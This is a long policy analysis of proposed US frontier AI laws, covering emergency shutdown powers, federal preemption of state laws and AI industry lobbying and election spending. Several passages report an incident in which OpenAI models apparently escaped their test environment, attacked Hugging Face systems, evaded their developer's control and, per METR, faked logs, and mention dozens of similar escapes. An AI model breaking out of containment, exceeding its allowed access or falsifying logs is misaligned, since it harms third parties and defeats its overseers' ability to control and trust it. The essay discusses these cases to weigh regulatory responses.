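On 12 June, the administration nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International) reports that the administration lifted the controls on 30 June and customers regained access the next day. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis for the controls and that the legal technology company Legion LegalTech sued. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners.

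The episode shows that officials without a dedicated power to restrict a model can still turn to a law written for another purpose, without the written finding, hearing and deadlines that section 8 requires. Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not have prevented the June action, because officials could say that export controls serve a different purpose, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

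In September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures could be useful, but courts cannot enforce the accord, so a company that ignored its auditor would face only embarrassment and White House disapproval.

### What officials could have ordered in July

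The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of these powers because the models were running inside OpenAI and caused no physical harm. Most dates in the table run from 21 July, when OpenAI publicly identified the models as its own. The table assumes that each measure was already in force.

| Power | Would it have applied? | Possible order | Earliest realistic date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 or original RAISE release ban | No, because testing was exempt | None under the ban | None |
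| Corrective order | Probably | Repair the test environment before running more hacking tests | 21 July, or May with earlier reporting |
| Section 8 emergency order | Uncertain | Restrict or suspend internal use | 21 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act order | Triggers met, coverage uncertain | Anything from limited access to shutdown | 21 July |
| S. 5616 veto | No, because it covered only deployment | None | None |

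The release bans fail because companies have to be able to test a model to discover that it is dangerous. SB 1047 would have helped in other ways, since it also required companies to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and to be able to shut a model down. California could have sued over the weak test environment, but getting a court order would have taken weeks at best.

Of these powers, a corrective order best fits the facts of this case. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July showed that the test environment had failed. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the models had chained together weaknesses in its own research systems and those of Hugging Face. An official would not have needed to predict a catastrophe to order repairs. If OpenAI had been required to report the irregular activity it noticed in May, an earlier order might have prevented the attack.

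Section 8 would have required a harder judgement. The Secretary could have pointed out that the models had carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both listed routes to catastrophe. The same behaviour directed at a bank or hospital network could plausibly cause $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could have replied that the attack was over, the damage was limited and the models had only been trying to get the answers to a test. On that evidence, a provisional order confining the models to properly isolated machines would have been defensible, but suspending all internal use would have been much harder to justify.

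If the Secretary had served an order on 21 July, OpenAI would have had until 31 July to request a hearing, with a decision due by 30 August. METR's findings about hundreds of agents and faked logs came out in late August, so they could have informed the final order, which the Secretary would have had to issue by 4 September. The first 45 days would have been useful for gathering evidence as well as containing the models. But even an order on 21 July would have come five days after Hugging Face announced that it had stopped the attack.

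Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to this case, and its triggers fit the case closely. Its weak point is the coverage test. Anadolu Agency reports that the act covers a company only if it offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. One of the two models was unreleased, so OpenAI could have argued that the model was exempt. That argument would probably fail if the act counted an entire family of models as one technology.

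### The case for disclosure first

Supporters of disclosure argue that officials know less about frontier models than their developers do. A regulator might ban a harmless model because of a frightening test result, or approve a dangerous one because officials didn't ask the right question. If developers publish their frameworks and report incidents, the government can learn before it makes important decisions.

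But officials can acquire much of this knowledge. S. 5616 would have let its office hire up to 50 people outside normal federal pay and hiring rules, and would have brought in staff from agencies that work on nuclear weapons, disease and cybersecurity. The government also lacks knowledge partly because developers control access to their models. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) notes that METR had only limited access for a 2024 evaluation. A developer that restricts outside testing has weak grounds for objecting that outsiders do not understand its models.

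The lack of agreed safety standards is a stronger objection. Nobody can say what score on a virology test makes a model too dangerous to release. Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, objecting that the bill targeted large models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He wanted regulation based on evidence of actual risks, and warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* quotes him as calling the bill "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public."

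*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, partly agreed. Its working group, co-led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, recommended considering a model's assessed risks and how widely people use it, as well as its size. It also wanted rules proportionate to the risk. But the report warned that the opportunity to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely" and that the cost of inaction could be "extremely high".

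Models have escaped their test environments in dozens of incidents, which have begun to provide the evidence Newsom wanted in 2024. These incidents support some basic requirements, such as isolating a model during a hacking test, though they don't give officials a precise threshold for bioweapons risk. A government can impose those requirements now and wait for better science before setting the rest. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that companies may then do the minimum and stop competing on safety, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". That is a real danger, but several companies have already weakened their voluntary promises without such a baseline.

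Mistaken bans are also expensive. If an official wrongly suspends the model that brings in $17.8 million a day, and the provisional order lasts its full 45 days, the developer loses about $800 million in sales. Lost sales are only a rough measure of the loss to society, because some customers will switch to a rival while others will lose a service worth far more to them than its price.

An official can use that figure to work out how likely a catastrophe must be to justify the order, assuming the order would remove the risk completely. For a catastrophe that would cause $1 billion in damage, the chance must be above 80%. For one that would kill 100,000 people, a loss that standard US valuations put at $1.3 trillion, a chance of about 0.06% is enough. People who agree on the cost of a mistake may therefore still disagree about emergency powers because they differ on how bad the worst outcome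 could be.

Officials may also deliberately misuse a power. A Secretary of Commerce answers to the President, and the administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon before it forced the company to withdraw its models in June. A future Secretary could threaten a company with an emergency order to make it support the White House. Written findings, notice to Congress and deadlines make this harder, but the best protection is a court that can act immediately, which section 8 lacks and California's proposal includes.

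### The case for control

Under a disclosure law, the developer alone decides whether to accept a risk that mostly falls on other people. Even an honest company will tend to underestimate a danger when its rivals are about to release something better. Defenders of disclosure reply that companies understand their models best and would suffer badly from a disaster. That is a good reason to let companies make most decisions, but officials still need a remedy when a company gets one badly wrong. California's shutdown proposal follows this approach by applying only if the company refuses to act.

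Some harm is also irreversible. Officials cannot undo an epidemic or recall a model once its weights are public. If a developer publishes the weights on Monday and the Secretary issues an emergency order on Tuesday, the order won't remove the copies that thousands of people have already made. Approval before release is the only control in the table that gives officials a reliable chance to act in time.

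The strongest objection to an approval rule is that openness has value. After the attack on his company, Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, argued that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Independent researchers can also study public weights in ways that a company would not allow. Any approval rule should therefore cover only frontier models whose developers want to publish the weights. A model available only through the developer's servers can be switched off later, so it needs prior approval much less.

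Finally, governments tend to use emergency powers too late. Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and the July dates support his view. This is a better argument for acting earlier than for not creating the power, as Thierer concludes. However, officials who act earlier have weaker evidence and are more likely to be wrong.

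Mistaken corrective orders cost far less than mistaken suspensions. If repairing a test environment costs $5 million, 160 unnecessary repairs would cost as much as one mistaken 45-day suspension. Officials could also start with a small order and escalate only if the developer ignores it. A refusal to fix a known weakness would itself be good evidence for an emergency order.

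## Whether federal law should replace state law

Preemption is when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can forbid states from regulating a subject. Even where Congress has not done so, a state rule has no effect if it conflicts with a federal one, for example because nobody could obey both.

If a state requires developers to report serious incidents within 24 hours and Congress then sets a national deadline of 72 hours, the result depends on whether the federal deadline is a floor or a ceiling. If it is a floor, the state's stricter deadline still applies there. If it is a ceiling, it overrides the state's, and developers have 72 hours everywhere. A developer could meet both deadlines by reporting within 24 hours, so a court probably wouldn't find a conflict unless Congress had made its intention clear. Much of the argument is therefore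 about the wording of the one clause that would state that intention.

### From the moratorium to the White House framework

In 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws to the budget bill. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

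President Trump also tried to act without Congress. That November he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left in a federal broadband fund after paying for the networks.

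An executive order can direct federal lawyers but can't repeal a state statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this point about each of the administration's moves. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal rule. No federal frontier safety statute exists for SB 53 to conflict with. A claim that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce would also be difficult. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected that kind of challenge to a California law banning the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere. The argument that SB 53 compels speech looks stronger than either.

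The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law on discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a milder law based on notices. The suits may have contributed to the change, though legislators had already postponed the act once. They set no precedent for frontier safety laws, which concern a different kind of harm and impose different duties. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a theory that existing federal rules override parts of laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency lacks the power to override state laws.

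The White House went back to Congress on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. That same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had led the move to strike the moratorium, released a draft bill that combined preemption with protections for children and artists. Even Republicans sympathetic to preemption evidently wanted federal rules in return for giving up the state ones.

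### The three-year freeze

The June draft of the Great American AI Act offered more in exchange. It would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but let them regulate what happens after a model's release. Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that preemption with no meaningful federal standard "is a moratorium", and that she wouldn't sign on to one. The freeze would have ended in December 2029 if Congress had passed the draft in 2026. She wanted that date to force a review. Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts, has no expiry date to force one.

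The sunset clause did not persuade many critics. Two technology trade groups backed the draft, but the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed it, as did 203 state lawmakers from 42 states. In a letter quoted by Broadband Breakfast, the lawmakers warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalls, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Institute for Law & AI also opposed the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

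### What section 9 would displace

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, took roughly that approach. Section 9 replaces the broad reference to development with three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In these areas, a state may not "adopt or enforce" a rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. States keep their general laws, their rules for companies and people who use AI, their protections for minors, and control over their own purchases.

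Section 9 contains no sunset clause, so the forced review that Trahan had defended in June is gone, and the ceiling on state law would last until Congress changed it.

The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that states create after the federal law passes, in which case SB 53 would survive, or obligations beyond the federal ones, in which case California might keep enforcing the parts of SB 53 that match federal law. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, which suggests the sponsors meant neither. But a court would start from the text, and "new" is an odd way to describe a statute already in force.

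A more practical problem is that state duties could lapse before the federal ones begin. Section 9 has no start date, so it would normally take effect on enactment. If the bill were enacted on 1 March 2027 and courts accepted the sponsors' reading, California could no longer enforce its framework duty from that day. The first federal frameworks would be due a year later, and the first report from a licensed verifier could take until the summer of 2029. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this gap and to the missing sunset in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*. The auditing institute AVERI asked the sponsors to keep state laws in place until the federal replacements "are ready", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

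The incident clause also leaves a permanent gap, because it covers safety incidents involving any "AI model", while the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. If a model below the computing threshold escaped its test environment, no federal rule would require a report, and section 9 would stop a state from requiring one. The clauses on disclosure and audits are probably narrower, because they depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the bill ties to frontier models.

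### Why Public Knowledge changed its position

Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act. The group had warned that a clause in the June draft would prevent states from adopting even light-touch rules on AI transparency and evaluation, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

The June draft would have overridden California's training-data law, AB 2013, without creating a federal duty to publish the same information. This was in effect a moratorium on state rules for that subject. The July bill's clause, section 9, is narrower and overrides state law only where a federal rule replaces it. Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge had argued that frontier AI needs binding rules rather than voluntary ones. The July bill included binding rules and left state privacy and consumer protection laws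 in place.

To get a narrower ceiling, the group accepted one with no end date. The broad ceiling it replaced would have lapsed after three years. This is a reasonable trade if the federal rules turn out to be good, but Americans for Responsible Innovation was less willing to count on that.

### Where development ends and use begins

Trahan defended the June draft by distinguishing a model's development from its use, but many rules involve both. The first two entries under the June draft in this table give the view of Trahan's office. The other answers are interpretations of the two texts.

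| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act, section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish a summary of their training data (AB 2013) | Falls | Probably survives |
| AI-made images carry a watermark (SB 942) | Falls in part | Probably survives |
| Developers test models before release but need not publish the results | Probably falls | Probably survives |
| An outside laboratory tests models for catastrophic risk before release | Probably falls | Falls |
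| Hospitals buy only models that have passed a test | Probably survives | Probably survives |

AB 2013 requires a training-data summary when a product reaches Californians, so it resembles a regulation of use, although the summary describes what the developer did months earlier. Under section 9, the law's subject matters more than the timing. AB 2013 deals with issues such as copyright and personal data, so it falls outside the clause unless a court accepts that data disclosures relate to catastrophic risk.

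A watermark appears only when somebody generates an image, but making one that resists editing may require the developer to change how the model produces images. A rule requiring such a watermark would then govern both the model's output and its design.

The duty to test is the hardest case. Testing is part of development, but a state could make it a condition of sale by barring companies from offering untested models to residents. Trahan said the June draft preserved laws on anything that happens "upon or after" release, which would have given the state an argument for such a rule, though the developer would have had a stronger argument against it. The 203 lawmakers expected lawsuits of this kind. The hospital rule achieves a similar result with less legal risk, because it binds the buyer and lets the developer decide whether selling to hospitals is worth the effort.

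More strangely, Section 9 would stop states from imposing fairly mild duties but leave much of their power to impose severe ones. A state could apparently require a developer to test its models but not to publish its findings about catastrophic risk. A state ban on releasing dangerous models, or an emergency shutdown power like the one California is considering, also falls outside the three areas, although a developer could argue that it conflicts with the federal emergency power. SB 53's protection against retaliation would probably survive as well, which matters because the FRONTIER Act has none.

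### How much of a patchwork exists

Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, added that such rules would make the country fall behind China. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. The analysis counted 131 enacted in 2025, while only three states have frontier safety laws.

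Those three laws are nearly identical, and a developer could meet every reporting deadline by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone's life is in danger. It would also need an auditor for Illinois from 2028 and ownership filings in two states. The states' main duties do not conflict. If the extra work took ten people at $400,000 each, it would cost $4 million a year, which is 0.8% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and about 0.006% for one with $65 billion.

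Real conflicts exist elsewhere in technology law. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, pointed to states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do it. He also argued that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. Neither point applies well to frontier safety laws, which put their heaviest duties on a handful of very rich companies.

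The patchwork of state laws could still grow, as it did for data-breach notification. California's notification law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 all fifty states had one, with different definitions and deadlines. Companies manage these differences mainly by paying lawyers. State legislators who work on AI say they are trying to avoid the same outcome for AI by coordinating their bills. But California's November recommendations include a cap on recursive self-improvement, which no other state has adopted.

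That cap raises the best argument for federal authority. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a limit in California would affect users in Ohio who have no vote there. Catastrophes also cross state lines, and the federal government has classified knowledge of weapons that no state office can match. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286 and opposes broad preemption, agreed on the panel that Washington should handle these catastrophic risks. The argument is much weaker for disclosure, which is most of what section 9 takes from the states, because an extra report to Sacramento does not burden people in Ohio.

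### Experiment, speed and an empty standard

States can try different rules and let Congress copy the ones that work. The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this, since it borrows most of its disclosure duties from SB 53. But the three laws are nearly identical, so they test few different rules, which weakens this argument just as it weakens the patchwork argument. The main exception is the Illinois audit requirement. Section 9 would probably end it before the first audit in 2028, so nobody would learn whether it worked.

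States have also moved faster than Congress. California had recommendations for new legislation four months after the attack on Hugging Face, while the FRONTIER Act has stayed in committee. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the June freeze.

The greater danger is a federal standard that requires little. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks declared that many state lending laws, including those against predatory mortgages, did not apply to the banks it supervised, though it had no equally strict rules of its own. Economists still dispute how much the decision contributed to bad loans. Congress narrowed the regulator's power to override state law in 2010, after the financial crisis, but in the meantime states could not apply those laws to national banks. States would be in the same position if an Under Secretary reduced the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements to a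 list of headings.

The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, compared the June draft to the Clean Air Act and promised a single standard with several enforcers, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The comparison partly weakens the case for a federal standard that states cannot exceed, because the Clean Air Act generally lets states set stricter limits for factories and power plants.

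The FRONTIER Act also lets state attorneys general sue, but its section on licensed verifiers gives the federal Attorney General priority. Once he sues a developer, no state may start a case over the same violation, and any state case under way must pause until the federal one ends. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak suit and settle it cheaply. If the court entered the settlement as a final judgment, the states might be unable to pursue the violation afterward.

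### Trahan's floor

Trahan's November revision would make section 9 a floor, so state laws more protective than the bill would stay in force. This would remove most of the danger of an empty standard, because states could add requirements to it.

Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. A state might require reports within 24 hours but only after an injury, while federal law allowed 72 hours and required no injury. If courts compared the rules one provision at a time, a developer could manage by reporting injuries within one day and other incidents within three. If they compared whole statutes, a developer could spend years arguing that the state's faster deadline didn't make up for its narrower definition of an incident. Butler preferred a strong federal law that matches the best state protections and leaves courts to resolve direct conflicts under the ordinary rules.

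For now, a federal floor would change less than either side suggests. The federal 72-hour deadline would replace California's 15-day one, and New York's and Illinois's deadlines are already 72 hours. A floor would make more difference once a state passed another ambitious law. The industry wants to prevent such laws, which is why Republicans may reject a floor.

AVERI's request suggests a compromise they might find easier to accept. Congress could keep a ceiling on disclosure and audits but delay it for each federal duty until that duty was working, and restore the sunset clause. California's framework duty would then lapse only when the first federal frameworks were due, and Illinois could keep its audits until federal auditors had delivered their first reports.

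## Who lobbied and what they asked for

Much of the technology industry wants a federal limit on how strict state AI laws can be, because it expects states to keep passing stricter ones. Earlier, companies and advocacy groups lobbied over each state bill separately, and the AI companies did not all take the same side. In the table, a dash marks an unclear position.

| Participant | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
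|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against it, then supported it once signed | Supported the amended law | —, but wants mandatory federal standards |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Supported | Supported the amended law | —, but circulated a narrower bill |
| Google | Opposed | — | — | — |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against it | — | — |
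| Andreessen Horowitz (venture capital) | Opposed | Raised constitutional objections | Raised constitutional objections | — |
| Trade associations | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Two backed the June draft |
| Safety organisations | Center for AI Safety supported it | Encode sponsored it | Encode supported it | AVERI supported it; Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted changes |
| Labour, civil-rights and consumer groups | The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it | — | — | AFL-CIO opposed the June draft; Public Knowledge endorsed the July bill |

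KQED reported in 2024 that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were lobbying against SB 1047 and a bill on discrimination by AI, and that OpenAI had hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring.

Eight California Democrats in Congress also asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). One of them, Scott Peters, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act two years later, although that bill would let an official suspend a model without first going to court. These positions are consistent if he mainly objected to a state making the rules.

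### Money for lobbying and elections

Companies must report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. The forms list the bills a company discussed with officials, but not how much it spent on each bill or which side it took. Meta's total also covers subjects such as children's safety and tax, so it is a poor measure of what the company spent on frontier AI rules.

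Two networks of super PACs account for most of the AI-related money in election filings. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants a single, light federal framework to override state rules. The other, Public First, was founded in response and wants stricter safeguards.

| Network | Main known donors | The network's own figure | Recorded spending on candidates |
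|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Founders of Andreessen Horowitz, $50 million; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | $140 million committed | $37.3 million |
| Public First | Anthropic, $20 million; Anthropic staff, about $3.2 million | More than $63 million spent | $26.4 million |
| Meta's committees | Meta | — | $1.9 million by 22 June |

The recorded spending for Leading the Future comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which compiles federal filings. The Public First figure is the sum of $18.5 million for its Democratic arm, from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), and $7.9 million for its Republican arm, from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The Meta figure comes from a tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026). Meta set up its committees mainly for state races, so a count of congressional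 spending would miss much of its activity.

Both large networks claim more money than their filings show. Leading the Future said it had raised more than $125 million in 2025, while its committees reported a little over $50 million, as Sludge (2026) pointed out. Pledges and gifts to its nonprofit arm, which does not have to name its donors, could each explain part of the gap.

A handful of people supplied nearly all the money that the network did report. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the two Brockmans each gave the lead committee $12.5 million in 2025. The committee's other receipts totaled about $310,000, most of it bank interest.

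Public First's $63 million figure also comes from the group itself, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The part that does not appear in the candidate filings probably includes issue advertising and transfers to other committees.

Reports differ on Anthropic's share of the network's money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said in June that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million, which would be a quarter of the $80 million total. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put the share at half. Public filings can't settle the question because the network's parent, Public First Action, which campaigns for transparency, is a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret.

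### How the candidates fared

Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, spent $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of the network's recorded total. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

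Bores lost by four points, which was the result Leading the Future wanted, but how much its money contributed is unclear. Nearly twice as much AI money was spent supporting him as opposing him. The attacks could still have caused his defeat, or the support could have kept the race that close. Fortune (2026) noted that this was the first race to set the two sides directly against each other, and concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money across 35 elections.

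In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won (85%), with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the results. Of the 17 backed by Public First, 10 won (59%). But Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats. A group that backs 40 certain winners and 8 candidates with even chances can expect 44 victories even if its support has no effect.

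The winning candidates Public First backed included Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI Act, and Scott Wiener. The network transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. In Florida, it spent about $860,000 supporting the Republican Scott Singer and another $740,000 opposing one of his primary opponents, but Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported in the Democratic primary. Leading the Future's most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, where it spent $5.2 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham.

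Winning candidates also don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future supported Representative Obernolte in his June primary, as Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported. Seven weeks later he introduced the FRONTIER Act. The network also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. In Oklahoma, both networks backed Kevin Hern for the Senate, so he may not do what at least one of them wants.

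The money may matter more as a warning to sitting legislators, who can see what happened to Bores. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective said after the election that legislators would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good, which supports his view. But Leading the Future has the easier task, as its spokesman hinted, because 41 senators can block most bills.

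### Requests and changes in the bills

If a company asks for a change and legislators then make it, the company may have influenced them. The table compares some requests with what happened afterwards.

| Bill | Request | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Anthropic wanted to stop the state from suing for negligence before a catastrophe | Legislators removed that power, and Newsom vetoed the bill anyway |
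| SB 53 | OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European rules | The state may accept an equivalent federal rule, but only for incident reports |
| SB 53 | OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training (August 2026) | No change so far |
| FRONTIER Act | Public Knowledge wanted the bill to displace less state law | The sponsors narrowed the clause in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Fathom wanted officials to be able to make companies fix known gaps early | Trahan's November revision includes corrective orders |

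Anthropic's request most closely matches the changes made to the bill. Consumer Watchdog noted that legislators adopted several of the company's recommendations, including weaker legal liability. Amendments from the same period also removed the penalty of perjury for false safety reports and replaced the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". But Wiener also needed votes, and a political scientist told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass. Wiener could have accepted them for that reason even if Anthropic had never written.

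OpenAI's first request succeeded only in part. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, the company argued that accepting other governments' standards would avoid "duplication and inconsistencies", according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. The enacted law does not let companies comply by meeting European standards, and a federal rule qualifies only if it is at least about as strict as California's.

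There is better evidence that opponents as a group influenced SB 53. Wiener said in August 2025 that he was negotiating with them ahead of a key committee vote (Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025)). The Assembly committee's analysis then attributed several changes to their concerns, including the higher revenue threshold and the narrower incident definition. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the final version also cut the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and let companies redact trade secrets.

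It is much harder to trace any of these changes to a particular company. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener about late changes to the whistleblower section, he could not recall key details. A committee also withheld its direct communications with him and his staff under an exemption it could have waived.

Comparing requests with amendments also misses influence that came before the first draft. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed it, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was mostly about disclosure. If the companies' lobbying contributed to the veto, its largest effect on SB 53 was to keep some provisions out of the first draft. But Newsom had his own reasons for the veto, and his expert working group also favoured transparency, so lobbying can't fully explain the shift to disclosure.

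The same method would show that advocacy groups are influential, since Public Knowledge and Fathom both got changes they wanted with far less money than Meta spends on lobbying. In all these cases, the sponsors might have made the changes because they agreed with the argument for them.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. It then backed the laws in New York and Illinois, and on 21 August 2026 it asked California to make SB 53 stricter. The attack on Hugging Face a month earlier probably prompted that request, but it can't explain the whole change in OpenAI's position, because OpenAI had supported New York's law when Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025.

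OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* explains that states would adopt compatible core protections while Congress argues, until those protections become the national standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode questioned the phrase ("Seems kinda like normal federalism to me") but welcomed OpenAI's admission that a model can be dangerous before its release.

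OpenAI's view of state laws has changed more than its aims. In 2025 it wanted one set of rules and tried to get California to defer to federal and European ones. When Congress failed to act, near-identical state laws became another way to get uniform rules. OpenAI could also support Illinois's audit requirement, which is stricter than anything in SB 53, because a company that operates nationwide can tolerate an additional duty if other states copy it exactly.

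Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, now wants a federal law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. That goes well beyond disclosure, but he has not specified who would order a pause or on what evidence.

There are good reasons to be sceptical of these requests. OpenAI made its August request ten days before California's legislative session ended, which left little chance of passing it. The chief executive of Hugging Face had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks eighteen days earlier. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models in training if California did not change the law. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI and now leads AVERI, observed that some of the companies asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before.

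The Brockmans' donations make OpenAI's position harder to interpret. They gave the money personally, and the company is not responsible for how they spend it. Still, OpenAI supported New York's law while its president was one of the largest donors to the network that campaigned against the law's author. After the Bores race, Brockman called off a further $25 million donation because OpenAI employees protested. The legislature can test the company's position in 2027 by introducing OpenAI's August proposal as a bill and seeing whether the company lobbies for its own wording when it might become law.

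### Do the rules protect large companies?

Critics who accuse large AI developers of regulatory capture usually say the developers want expensive rules because smaller competitors can't afford them. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports this criticism of Anthropic, and others have made the same criticism of OpenAI's August request.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the proposal could create a "moat" around established developers, because new companies would also have to pay for staff, monitoring technology and review committees. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) compared this with OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom, in which the company made nearly the same argument against state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." OpenAI says its own new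 safeguards have come at "great cost" and used significant computing power. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary, whatever OpenAI's motive.

Most of this charge does not apply to the existing laws because of their size thresholds. SB 53 requires safety plans only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and SB 1047 would have exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model. Legislators also raised SB 53's threshold fivefold before passing it. This released medium-sized companies from its main duties, which large companies trying to burden their competitors would not have wanted.

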